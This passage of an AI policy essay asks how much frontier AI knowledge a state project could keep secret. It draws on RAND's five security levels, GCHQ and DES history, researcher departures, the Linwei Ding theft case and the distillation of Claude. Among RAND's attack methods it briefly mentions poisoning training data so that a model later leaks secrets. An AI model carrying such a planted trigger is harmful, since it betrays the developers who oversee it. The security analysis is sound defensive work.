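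Hattingh examined bills in New York, California, Michigan and Illinois as they stood in September 2025. All four would have made developers publish their plans for preventing catastrophes, and all four let developers make any deletions they considered necessary to protect trade secrets. State officials could ask for the full text under every bill except California's, but none set out a way to contest a deletion. California enacted its version later that month with an exemption for trade secrets. Hattingh proposes requiring companies to disclose a trade secret if the public needs it to understand a catastrophic risk.

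Waiting could make such a rule harder to pass. American courts treat trade secrets as property, and the Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that this could apply to data a pesticide maker had given the government under a promise of secrecy, but not to data submitted after that promise ended. Hattingh fears that generous exemptions now will give AI companies a similar expectation of secrecy. A legislature could avoid much of the problem, though, by making disclosure a condition of some benefit.

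Voluntary promises have not settled how much AI companies disclose. Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, reports that in August 2025, 60 British lawmakers accused DeepMind of breaking its safety commitments by publishing a report on Gemini 2.5 Pro late. Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, cites Reuters reporting that Anthropic and OpenAI have also sought significant control over what outside evaluators may publish about their models, out of concern for trade secrets.

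### What nobody can take back

No later rule could make the transformer secret again, nor could it do so for next-token training, refining a model with people's ratings, mixtures of experts or distillation. Textbooks and university courses teach these methods, and engineers around the world use them daily. Computers in many countries also hold the weights of many capable models and the code that runs them.

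It would be just as hard to withdraw the knowledge that predicting text can lead to something useful. A sensible manager could doubt this in 2017, but today anyone with an internet connection can see that it has. The public record is thinner for the most recent work, especially on data and the details of large training runs. Still, if a government classified all AI research tomorrow, a foreign laboratory would have DeepSeek's report and Meta's October weights to start from.

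## Which parts of frontier AI knowledge can be kept

A state project could protect only what the leading developers have so far kept to themselves. That includes:

- the weights of closed and unreleased models;
- algorithmic insights;
- training data, and the recipes for selecting it and running the training;
- engineering know-how, much of it tacit;
- the bare fact that a developer has reached some result.

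Security researchers used to concentrate on protecting model weights. In May 2025, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) still listed the security of algorithmic secrets as a separate question that needed research. RAND, an American research organisation, published a scheme for protecting weights in 2024 and added one for algorithmic insights in July 2026. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) explains that insights are harder to protect because the same insight can be in code, documents, chat messages and people's heads, so securing any one of these is not enough.

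### A terabyte and a paragraph

Suppose a thief has broken into the servers that hold a model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each. The file is 10¹² bytes, or 8 × 10¹² bits. Over a connection that carries 100 megabits a second, copying it takes

8 × 10¹² ÷ 10⁸ = 80,000 seconds,

or about 22 hours. The developer can make this much slower. If it caps all traffic leaving those servers at one megabit a second, the theft takes three months, and somebody has a good chance of noticing. A company that sells access has to set the cap higher, because its customers' answers leave by the same route. A state project without customers could set it very low, and would then have to worry mainly about people carrying the file out on a drive.

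A paragraph of 1,000 characters takes up about a kilobyte, a billionth of the size of the weights, and the central formula of the transformer fits on one line. Even the capped connection can transmit such a paragraph in 8 milliseconds. Anyone who has understood it can also leave the building with it in their head, where no scanner can detect it.

Training data are bulkier than weights. Fifteen trillion tokens at about four bytes each come to 60 terabytes, which would take 56 days to send at 100 megabits a second. But much of the text comes from the public web, so a rival would gain more from knowing which sources to use, what to throw away, and how to mix the rest. The main points of that recipe might fill a few pages.

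### What makes an insight hard to keep

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define algorithmic insights as novel techniques, methods or design know-how that materially improve an AI system, for example by making it cheaper, more capable or easier to deploy. The definition covers both the idea and the code that implements it. Training recipes, methods for cleaning data and much engineering know-how count as insights, but weights, raw data and anything already public do not.

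Some of these insights concern training itself, such as rules for dividing a computing budget between a larger model and more text. Others improve a model after its main training, or make it run faster or answer better in use. Techniques applied after the main training are often cheap, so a small group could use a stolen one to improve an open-weight model that it could not have trained itself.

Six properties of an insight, including its size, access and medium, help a developer decide how to treat it. Size matters because a person can memorise a tuning trick but not a training pipeline of tens of thousands of lines of code. Access matters because every engineer who needs a technique for his job is another person a spy can approach. The medium determines which kinds of theft are possible. A training recipe that exists as code, as a document and in its developers' memories can be hacked,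 copied or revealed in a friendly conversation at a conference.

Observability is how well outsiders can detect an insight from the product. A subtle training trick may leave no visible sign. But customers can see that a model reasons at length before it answers, and rivals can then try to build one that does the same.

A thief would want an insight more if it is transferable and has a long shelf life. A transferable technique works on other models and other chips. Shelf life is how long the insight stays valuable, which lasts until a better technique replaces it or somebody else discovers it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat shelf life as a matter of value rather than security. For a state project, it also limits what security can do, because security measures cannot stop a rival from discovering the same technique independently.

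An insight's strategic value does not seem to depend on how easy it is to protect, which is the study's most awkward finding for a state project. Participants in RAND's workshop thought that something as important as the transformer could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. The finding is plausible, but it rests on their judgement and a few examples, and nobody has measured the correlation.

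The value of a stolen insight also depends on who steals it. A thief can run a model as soon as he has its weights. If he had instead stolen the method of refining models with human ratings before it was published, he would have needed chips, data and good engineers to use it, but he could have improved every model he trained from then on. A government that mainly fears criminals and terrorists should therefore protect model weights first. If it fears another state with its own AI industry, the insights may matter more than any one model.

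A developer cannot keep its insights secret without also protecting its weights, because the weights reveal some of the techniques used to make them, including the architecture.

### RAND's twenty experts

RAND consulted 20 experts in May 2025, ten at a two-day workshop in San Francisco and ten remotely. The researchers also held eight longer interviews. The experts rated how feasible each method of attack would be for attackers of different strengths, and how well various defences would work against it. The researchers compared the two sets of ratings to find defences that were too weak or stricter than necessary.

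They identified 44 methods of attack, including 38 from the earlier study of weights and six new ones specific to insights. Five of the new ones involve watching, overhearing or talking to people, such as looking over someone's shoulder or drawing out a former employee. In the sixth, an attacker poisons training data so that a model later reveals insights. The experts worried most about human sources, including employees who reveal something by accident. They thought even an amateur could exploit some weaknesses, such as exposed passwords.

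Nearly all the panel's members worked on subjects such as security engineering, hardware or espionage, and only one had expertise in AI research. Their views on how secrets escape are therefore better founded than any view of which secrets matter most or how much a given rule would slow research. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues do not estimate the damage from particular thefts or say which insights a developer should protect, and they warn that their list of attacks is incomplete. They base their recommended defences on expert judgement and past incidents rather than on trials against real attackers.

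### Five levels of protection

The study matches five levels of security to five classes of attacker. The levels are cumulative, so a developer at level 4 also does everything that levels 1 to 3 require.

| Level | Attacker it is meant to stop | Attacker's rough resources | What the developer adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | One person, several days, $1,000 | Basic security, such as encryption and two-step login |
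| 2 | Professional hacker looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 | Sharing of sensitive research only with teams that need it |
| 3 | Criminal group or disloyal employee | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million | Formal compartments, staff screening and monitoring |
| 4 | Leading state agency on a standard operation | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million | Isolated networks, shielded rooms, limits on travel and remote work |
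| 5 | Most capable states on a top-priority operation | 1,000 specialists, several years, $1 billion | Physically separate compartments, government-style clearances, no remote work |

A disloyal employee counts as a level 3 attacker despite having little money, because he already has access. RAND claims only that one could plausibly expect a level 5 system to stop most top-priority operations by the strongest states.

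A developer can choose different security levels for different secrets. It might protect its weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2 if it thinks spies are more likely to go after the weights. That would be much easier than protecting both at level 4, but a state project that wanted to keep its methods from China would need at least level 4 for both.

### Working at levels 4 and 5

At level 4, researchers leave their phones and watches outside the secure area, which has no Wi-Fi. They need a colleague's authorisation to open the most sensitive material, and they cannot use AI coding assistants that run on an outside company's servers. They can work remotely only from an approved fixed location. They must get permission before travelling abroad, report personal relationships that might expose them to pressure, and submit papers and blog posts for review. Guards may search their bags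 when they leave. They must also take holidays, partly because a colleague who covers for them may notice something odd. Each researcher's copy of a secret document may contain small deliberate changes that will identify that researcher if the copy turns up elsewhere.

Level 5 allows no remote work on the protected insights. Staff can discuss them only in approved secure areas, and may have to live on site or next door. Access requires a single country's security clearance, or an equivalent check, which would exclude many of the foreign researchers at American laboratories. Staff in the most sensitive compartments work in one at a time, with a cooling-off period before they move to another. The buildings alone can take years to construct and approve, and RAND thinks a developer might need the government's help.

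The study illustrates compartmentalization with a fictional researcher, Dr Chen, who chooses training data. Another team has a recipe that makes training much cheaper, and she needs to know how well it works with different mixtures of data.

Suppose an employee needs part of another team's recipe. With no compartments, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read, and she downloads it to her laptop. At level 2, her manager asks the other team for a summary of the part she needs. At level 3, the summary passes through a logged channel, and software raises an alert because the two teams have never exchanged material before. Level 4 adds approval by two people, separate encryption keys for each team, and a hidden mark in her copy.

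At level 5, Dr Chen does not know who works on the recipe. She sends her request through an administrator who is not cleared to see the technical content. Two researchers in the other compartment write a summary, a security officer checks it, and two people carry it to a handover point on a removable drive. A spy in her team would learn very little about the recipe, so an attacker has to penetrate each compartment separately.

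But the example depends on Dr Chen knowing what to ask. If the recipe and the data interact in a way neither team expects, the summary will probably leave that out. Szilard blamed compartments for a failure of this kind in 1940. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues accept that AI researchers often have to combine ideas from several areas, and call the rule against working in two top compartments particularly challenging. They do not estimate how much it would slow the research. Level 5 is in some ways stricter than Los Alamos, which held a weekly colloquium.

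A coding assistant that can read a company's whole codebase may accidentally reveal one team's secret to another. To prevent this, a state project would have to restrict each assistant to one compartment, losing part of the benefit of having an assistant that can read the whole project.

The experts disagreed about how far security measures should go. Some with a background in ordinary cybersecurity doubted that soundproof and shielded rooms were worth the money, while most from the intelligence world thought they were essential against hostile states. Almost none denied that the strictest rules would hurt productivity, but they differed over whether the secrets were worth the lost productivity.

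### Tents at OpenAI

OpenAI has already tried a version of this. SiliconANGLE (2025) described a system called "tenting", which lets only people admitted to a project see its code and data. The company used it in 2024 for o1, a model code-named Strawberry that reasons before it answers. According to Maginative's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown*, only project members could discuss o1 in shared office space. The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security* adds that OpenAI keeps internal systems offline unless someone approves a connection, and has introduced biometric access controls.

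Press reports presented these measures as a response to DeepSeek, which released a model in January 2025 that OpenAI suspected was copied from its own. The tent around o1 predates that model, so OpenAI had reasons for secrecy before DeepSeek became a serious rival. RAND places project-by-project access at level 3 and biometric checks at level 4. The press reports do not show whether OpenAI fully meets either level.

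Some employees found the rules almost impossible to work with. "You either had everything or nothing," one person told the Financial Times. OpenAI has since refined the system. Though anonymous, the remark points to a real weakness of large compartments: people outside may lack a result they need, while a spy inside has access to the whole project. Smaller compartments would limit what a spy could take, but would also lead to more exchanges like Dr Chen's.

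OpenAI could keep the details of o1's training inside the company by tenting, which limits information about a project to approved staff, but once it released the model, anyone could see that letting a model reason for longer improved its answers.

### How long secret mathematics lasted

Cryptography, the mathematics of codes, is a good test of how long an insight can stay secret. Its discoveries can be as compact as those in AI, and government agencies with strict security made some of them years before outsiders did.

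Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key. In January 1970 James Ellis, who worked for GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, proposed in a secret report that they might not need one. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method, which Cocks (1973), in *A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'*, set out in about a page. The receiver picks two large prime numbers, P and Q, and sends the sender only their product, N. The sender encodes a message, written as a number C, as

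D = the remainder when Cᴺ is divided by N.

Anyone can do this calculation, but reversing it is practical only for someone who knows P and Q, and no known method could recover them from a large N in a reasonable time. With the toy primes 5 and 7, N is 35 and the message 2 becomes 18. The receiver uses the primes to work out two exponents, 5 and 3. Dividing 18⁵ by 7 leaves a remainder of 2, as does dividing 18³ by 5. The only number below 35 that fits both remainders is 2, the original message. Two months later, Williamson (1974) described another method in *Non-Secret Encryption Using a Finite Field*.

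Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the general idea of public-key cryptography in 1976. They did not know of GCHQ's earlier work, as the U.S. Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast* confirms. In 1977 Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT independently found essentially the same method as Cocks, now called RSA. GCHQ's lead was therefore about six years for the idea and about four for a practical method.

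GCHQ did not reveal its part in inventing public-key cryptography until 1997, according to the NSA's *Clifford Cocks, James Ellis, and Malcolm Williamson*. For the last twenty years of that secrecy, it was protecting little more than the fact that it had been first. Diffie accepts that the British made the discovery independently, as Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers* reports. GCHQ also gained very little from its lead. Cocks recalls in Chalkdust's *In conversation with Clifford Cocks* that the agency considered using his method but decided it was too expensive at the time, a decision he thinks was correct.

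Differential cryptanalysis, a way of breaking codes, stayed secret much longer. An IBM team discovered it by 1974 while designing the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government adopted in 1977. DES scrambles a message in 16 rounds. Each round mixes in part of a secret key, k, and puts the result through eight lookup tables. The mixing operation, ⊕, compares two strings of bits and gives a 1 wherever they differ. If a codebreaker has two messages, m and m′, that went through with the same key, the key cancels out of the difference between them:

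(m ⊕ k) ⊕ (m′ ⊕ k) = m ⊕ m′.

The codebreaker therefore knows the difference between the two inputs to the tables without knowing the key. Some input differences lead to a particular output difference unusually often. The codebreaker can work out the key by following the likely differences from round to round over a huge number of message pairs.

IBM chose its tables to resist this technique. For any input difference, at most eight of the 32 input pairs with that difference give the same output difference. IBM published the whole cipher but not its reasons for choosing those tables. Coppersmith (1994), in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, explains that IBM kept those reasons secret after talks with the National Security Agency (NSA), the American counterpart of GCHQ, because the technique worked against many ciphers and publishing it would have weakened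 America's lead in codebreaking.

Outsiders came close in 1988, when Bert den Boer used some of the same ideas against a Japanese cipher. Adi Shamir and Eli Biham began studying differential cryptanalysis that year. *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems* (Biham and Shamir, 1990) showed that the technique could break versions of DES with up to 15 rounds faster than trying every key. Even their later attack on the full 16 rounds was impractical, because it needed about 160 trillion messages chosen by the attacker.

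The secret had lasted about fifteen years. Coppersmith helped design DES and admits to strong opinions about it, but anyone can check that the published tables meet the criteria he lists. Outsiders had worked out several of those criteria by studying the tables. The product therefore contained hints for years, but no outsider published the attack. The silence also had a drawback, because many people suspected that the government had hidden a weakness in DES.

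The difference is most likely due to the number of people working on each problem. Businesses and academics had their own reasons to want a code that needed no shared secret, whereas most expert codebreakers in the 1970s worked for governments. Frontier AI is much closer to the first case. Thousands of researchers in competing companies are looking for cheaper ways to train models, so keeping most insights secret for four to six years looks optimistic. Even a technique that no one else discovers may go out of date as algorithms improve. RAND cites an estimate that better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given result about every eight months between 2012 and 2023.

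An insight that appears only in very large training runs might stay secret longer, because few organisations have enough chips to find it. Two cases are too few to show how long secrets last on average. The true figure may be shorter than they suggest, because other intelligence agencies could have found the same mathematics earlier and said nothing, or longer, because the NSA may hold discoveries that nobody outside has matched yet.

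### Know-how and the bare fact

A hacker who copies every document about a training run still misses the engineers' tacit knowledge. But engineers take that knowledge with them when they resign, and it may be worth more to a new employer than the documents. The large codebases that hold part of a team's know-how are easier to guard, though many people need access to them.

The fact that a result has been achieved stays secret for the shortest time. A developer can keep it only until the model gets out or the staff talk. Rivals may guess it sooner, as Flyorov did in 1942, if a laboratory suddenly stops publishing. Rivals who know of the result must still find the method. Cocks found a method for public-key encryption almost four years after Ellis had argued that one should exist.

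The table sets out how well a determined state project could expect to keep each component.

| Component | Form | Likeliest way out | Ease of keeping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | One file of about a terabyte | Break-in or copied drive | Easiest, if the project never releases the model; public access would still allow distillation |
| Raw training data | Tens of terabytes | Large-scale copying | Easy to guard, but much of the text is public anyway |
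| Data and training recipes | Code, documents and memory | Stolen files, conversations | Hard, because several teams need them |
| Compact algorithmic insight | A paragraph or a formula | Conversation or independent discovery | Very hard; guards cannot prevent rediscovery |
| Engineering know-how | Skill and large codebases | Staff who change employers | Hard to steal, but easy to lose when people leave |
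| Bare fact of a result | A sentence | Product launch or announcement | Possible before release, impossible afterwards |

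## How knowledge leaves a laboratory

An AI company can lock up its files, but its engineers take what they have learned with them when they go home each evening, and they can resign at any time. Thieves also steal company documents, and competitors copy some of a model's abilities by training their own models on its answers.

### Free to leave

Many American employers ask staff to sign non-compete agreements, promising not to work for a competitor for some time after leaving, often a year. Most states enforce these agreements if the terms are reasonable. California, home to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, has refused to since 1872. Its Business and Professions Code voids any contract that restrains a person from "engaging in a lawful profession, trade, or business", with a few exceptions, such as the sale of a company. In 2008 the state's Supreme Court declined to add an exception for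 mild restrictions, and since 2024 the rule has covered contracts signed in other states.

California does not enforce most employee non-competes, so a researcher in San Francisco can resign on Friday and join a competitor on Monday. "Attention Is All You Need," the paper that introduced the transformer, had eight authors, all of whom had left Google by the end of 2023. Seven of them founded companies, and the eighth went to OpenAI. Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and started Anthropic in 2021. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Mira Murati, its chief technology officer, both resigned in 2024, and each had a new company within six months. A one-year non-compete would have delayed Anthropic and both of these newer companies.

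Hiring such people became very expensive in 2025. That summer Meta recruited from its competitors for a new laboratory, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Altman had an interest in making Meta's recruits sound mercenary, but a company would be unlikely to offer anything near that sum for knowledge it could get from published papers. Meta was paying for the work these people would do, and presumably also for what they already knew. Recruiting between laboratories continued into 2026, and in January two of Murati's co-founders returned to OpenAI.

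Many leading researchers at American laboratories come from abroad, often from China, and some go home. NDTV's *Ex-OpenAI Researcher Yao Shunyu Joins Tencent to Lead China’s AGI Push* attributes their return partly to uncertainty about American immigration policy and partly to Beijing's spending on talent. Wu Yonghui, a research vice president at Google DeepMind, left California in early 2025 to lead research at ByteDance's Seed laboratory. Alibaba reportedly hired Hao Zhou, also from DeepMind, to work on its Qwen models.

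### From OpenAI to Tencent

Yao Shunyu studied at Tsinghua University in Beijing and began a doctorate at Princeton in 2019, where he worked on getting language models to reason before they act. In ReAct, a method he helped develop there, a model writes out some reasoning, takes an action such as a web search, reads the result, and reasons again. He joined OpenAI in August 2024 and led the development of its first agent that could operate a computer, according to VietTimes' *Rời OpenAI về Trung Quốc ở tuổi 27* ("Leaving OpenAI for China at 27").

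He left OpenAI in September 2025, according to The Standard's *Former OpenAI technical researcher Tian Yonglong joins Tencent's LLM team*. In December, aged 27, he joined Tencent, the company behind WeChat, as chief AI scientist. He also runs its language-model and AI infrastructure departments. He has said that he personally wants China to have a long-term organisation for developing AGI.

郑 (2026), in *姚顺雨之后，又一名前OpenAI研究员加入腾讯* ("After Yao Shunyu, another former OpenAI researcher joins Tencent"), reports that Tencent's model team used to care a great deal about its place in public rankings and now aims to please users. Before the Hy3 model came out, Yao discarded a large amount of training data that did not help the model and concentrated on the quality of the rest. Tencent released an open-weight preview of Hy3 in April 2026 and the finished model by early July. Hy3 has 295 billion weights,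 of which 21 billion are used for each token, and Tencent claims that it performs as well as much larger flagship models. Tencent also put more computing into the last stage of training, so it is hard to say how much of any improvement is due to Yao.

It is just as hard to say how much he brought from OpenAI. ReAct was public before he got there, and every good team knows that poor text makes a poor model. But deciding how much to throw away takes judgement. A researcher who has watched a frontier developer make such decisions can save a new employer many failed experiments without repeating a single confidential figure. (Yao worked mainly on agents at OpenAI, so he may have seen little of its data work.)

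Yao plays down the importance of methods. In an interview translated in Sinica Podcast's *In the Second Half of Tencent’s AI Journey* (2026), he called current training methods a "universal hammer" and said that finding good problems was now harder. He said Tencent's many products were a big reason he had joined. He was speaking at a Tencent conference, where one would expect him to praise its products. If he is right, though, keeping methods secret protects less than it used to.

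If California had enforced a one-year non-compete against Yao, it would have kept him out of the post until September 2026, about two months after Hy3 appeared, though enforcing it against a company in Shenzhen would have been harder. He was still in the post that November, when Tencent released Hy4 after cutting back its cyber functions, according to the reporters Ding and Anderson.

Tian Yonglong, who had worked with Yao at OpenAI, followed him to Tencent in the summer of 2026. TechNode's *Former OpenAI researcher Yonglong Tian named Tencent Hunyuan multimodal head* (2026) relays a report that Tencent has since put him in charge of its multimodal models, which handle images as well as text. When a researcher leaves a company, colleagues who liked working with him may soon follow.

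### What a leaver may take

American law allows people to use their general skill and experience anywhere, but not a former employer's trade secrets. Courts generally treat a memorised secret like a copied one.

Knowledge that amounts to a trade secret stays confidential after an employee leaves the job. Linwei Ding, a Google engineer who went on trial in 2026, made no exception for trade secrets when the chairman of a Chinese start-up that had just hired him asked in August 2022 whether Google's internal library was confidential. The Wire China quotes his reply that the documents were, "but knowledge is not" once one has left the job.

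Suppose an engineer moves to a new company after two years of running large training jobs. A colleague asks her what learning rate to use, the setting that determines how much each training step changes the weights. Her feel for when a run is about to go wrong is general skill, but the exact settings her old employer found through forty expensive experiments are probably a trade secret. If she only advises against a rate her colleague suggests, she may be drawing on either, and she may not know which. Knowledge of what does not work can also be a trade secret, so even this advice could break the law.

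Her old employer will rarely find out, and it can do little in advance. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, a judge may not forbid someone to take a new job, and may attach conditions to the job only on evidence that the person is likely to misuse a secret, not just because the person knows many secrets.

A state project could go further than a company. Congress could override California's rule for the project's staff, and the government could hold them to secrecy for life, as it does with intelligence officers. It could also pay departing staff to stay at home for a year. At the pace of algorithmic progress that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite, the methods they remembered would then need about three times as much computing as the best methods at that point. Tacit knowledge goes out of date more slowly, so someone who can rescue a failing training run would still be very useful after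 a year off.

These measures do little about people whom American courts cannot reach. A researcher who has moved to Shenzhen can break his promise without much fear of prosecution. The project could hire only citizens it had vetted, but that would exclude many of the best people, who could then work for a competitor. During the Second World War the army could draft employees it suspected of spying. No peacetime government could do that to AI researchers, so a state project could slow, but not stop, the loss of know-how when researchers resign.

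### Fourteen thousand pages from Google

Ding joined Google in 2019 and worked on software for the data centres where it trains AI models. For about a year from May 2022, he copied internal documents into notes on his company laptop and uploaded them to a personal account. By the end of 2023 he had uploaded more than 14,000 pages, and prosecutors counted 105 trade secrets among them.

The secrets concerned the machines that train models. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, they covered Google's own AI chips, its network cards, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. In the previous section's terms, he took engineering know-how in written form.

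While still working at Google, Ding accepted a job as chief technology officer of Rongshu, a Beijing start-up, and then founded his own company, Zhisuan. In November 2023 he told investors in Beijing that fewer than ten people in the world had built or could build computing systems of this size, and that he was one of them.

Google had many of the usual safeguards. The US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) says that the company restricted these files to staff whose work involved them and logged data transfers. Its systems were also supposed to raise an alert when an employee's badge and account were used in different places. Ding gave his badge to an intern, who swiped it in California while Ding was in China, and Google failed to notice the mismatch. The monitoring software had also missed the earlier uploads, because copying the text removed the labels that identified documents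 as internal.

In early December 2023, Google noticed that Ding had uploaded 66 files. An investigator called him, unaware that he was in China. Ding said he was not looking for another job and signed a statement that he had deleted everything confidential. The investigator closed the case. Google discovered the rest at the end of the month, after an outsider told it about the presentation in Beijing. The FBI searched Ding's house on 6 January 2024, the day before his one-way flight to China.

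The government then needed a long time to establish what had been taken. In its first charges, in March 2024, it cited more than 500 files. A year later, US Department of Justice lawyers put the figure at more than 1,000.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. To prove economic espionage, prosecutors must show that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts in August because the evidence of such intent or knowledge was too weak. He called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

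On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison. The standard range was zero to six months, as NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* notes. Ding must also pay a $25,000 fine and more than $189,000 in restitution, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. The Justice Department is appealing against the loss of the espionage counts, and MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing against his conviction. In October the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan and four other Chinese companies.

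The theft may not have helped anyone much. Prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding had sent the files to anybody. He did give a start-up incubator a video in which, they alleged, he explained Google's technology as if it were his own product. An expert for the defence found it very implausible that anyone could rebuild even parts of the system from the 105 documents.

Ding's own job search supports the same conclusion, which one would expect from a defence expert. A recruiter passed on one Chinese company's concern that Google had built most of its infrastructure for itself, so its engineers might not adapt well elsewhere. Investors who turned down Rongshu's project wanted more technical detail before they could judge whether it was feasible. Zhisuan has since closed, according to Ding's lawyers.

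A state project could make this kind of theft much harder. Ding needed a laptop that could open secret documents and also connect to his personal account, and an isolated network would have no such laptops. Investigators would also have less activity to watch. Google's software records about six million uploads and downloads a day. If one in 100,000 looks suspicious, investigators have 60 new cases every day, which would help explain why one of them ended with a signed promise. Google has roughly 180,000 employees, so at the same rate per head, a project with 2,000 staff would record about 67,000 events a day and could investigate every suspicious one. It would still be vulnerable to someone like Fuchs, who needed the secret for his job and could memorize it.

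### Training on another model's answers

A competitor can learn from a model without meeting anyone who built it. To distil the model, it sends in a great many questions, collects the answers, and trains its own model to give similar ones. The training is the ordinary kind, except that another model wrote the text. For a question x and an answer made up of the tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the training program calculates

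loss = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁).

Here p is the probability that the pupil model assigns to each token of the teacher model's answer, given the question and the tokens before it. A token with a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one with a probability of 0.9 adds 0.11. Training adjusts the pupil's weights to reduce the total loss, which makes the pupil's answers more like the teacher's.

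A developer that distils its own model can get more out of each answer than an outsider can, because it can see the probability the teacher model assigned to every possible token. An outsider usually sees only the tokens the model produced.

Distillation transfers abilities that show in the stronger model's answers, such as breaking a programming task into sensible steps. A competitor can also transfer some of that model's judgement by using it to grade the answers of the model being trained. The competitor does not get the stronger model's weights, training data or architecture, or the engineering skill behind them. It also needs a fairly capable model to start with, since a weak one tends to pick up the style of the answers more readily than the ability behind them.

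Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) calls the technique legitimate but objects to competitors using it on Claude, Anthropic's model, without permission. In February 2026 the company accused three Chinese developers of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, and says the developers got access through resellers.

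| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | What Anthropic says it wanted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, marking of answers, and replies to political questions that would pass Chinese censorship |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, tool use, coding, data analysis, computer use and vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use |

MiniMax accounts for almost four-fifths of the total, and DeepSeek, the best known of the three, for less than one per cent. Anthropic says it detected MiniMax's activity while it was still under way. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours. The accounts averaged about 700 exchanges each. A busy programmer might have as many, so a single account's behaviour is weak evidence. Anthropic looked instead for large numbers of accounts that sent very similar requests.

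Sixteen million exchanges contain little text compared with what goes into a frontier model. If each exchange came to 1,000 tokens, they would total about 16 billion tokens, roughly a thousandth of the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek trained V3. Distillation on this scale cannot replace the main training. But developers use far less text in the later stages, when they teach a model to reason and use tools, so a few billion good tokens could make a real difference there.

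Anthropic also claims that these developers' rapid advances depend "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models. Its figures do not establish this. The company explained how it traced the accounts but did not publish the records, so outsiders cannot check them. It also has a stake in the answer because it supports limits on chip exports to China, which look less effective if Chinese developers advanced on their own.

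Others have made similar accusations. According to Just Security, OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had found ways round its access restrictions and systematically collected its models' outputs. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has said that Moonshot distilled Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* repeats his charge and mentions a September 2026 joint warning from the National Security Agency and other agencies about "industrial-scale" distillation by companies in China. Charges from several companies and agencies make it likely that a good deal of distillation went on, but they are weaker evidence of how much it helped.

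The Chinese government rejects the broader charge that its AI industry depends on stolen work. When the State Department imposed its sanctions over the Ding case, China's commerce ministry attributed the country's progress to long-term research and investment. Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) quotes the ministry as saying that China's achievements had "nothing to do with" stealing trade secrets.

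Distillation may not count as theft. Fortune (2026) raised the question of where standard industry practice begins. Opening accounts under false names breaks Anthropic's terms of service, but a trade secret has to be secret, and Anthropic gives Claude's answers to anyone who pays. Competitors may take apart a product they obtained lawfully, so a court would also have to decide whether a customer using a false name had obtained Claude's answers lawfully. American developers are in an awkward position to complain, since they trained their own models on a great deal of other people's writing without asking.

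A state project that kept its model for its own staff could stop distillation more easily than it could stop resignations, because nobody can train on the answers of a model they cannot query. Selling access only to approved customers would reduce the risk, but Anthropic has tightened its identity checks and built software to spot suspicious patterns, and the resellers still soon replace any account it bans. Even if the project admitted only a few hundred government contractors, it would have to monitor what they asked and where they sent the answers.

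## How long rivals take to match a frontier result

Even if a state project stopped every leak, secrecy could help it only for as long as the replication lag, the time between a developer's first result and a rival's matching one. The length of the lag depends on the starting point, and the easiest one to use is the first developer's public release. By that count, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus took 352 days to overtake OpenAI's GPT-4. But OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, seven months before releasing it, so the lag from the end of training was about eighteen months. Only the lag from the end of training would matter to a state project that released nothing, and outsiders can seldom measure it.

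Sometimes a company announces a result long before it releases the model. In July 2025 OpenAI said that an unreleased model had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and AI Frontiers noted the following month that the public would not get the model for months. Google DeepMind announced a gold medal two days after OpenAI. Both companies had worked on the same new problems, so the two-day gap is poor evidence of which could have solved them first, but neither can have been far ahead.

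The lag also depends on whether matching a result means getting the same score, even with a different method, or reproducing the original method.

### GPT-3 and its copies

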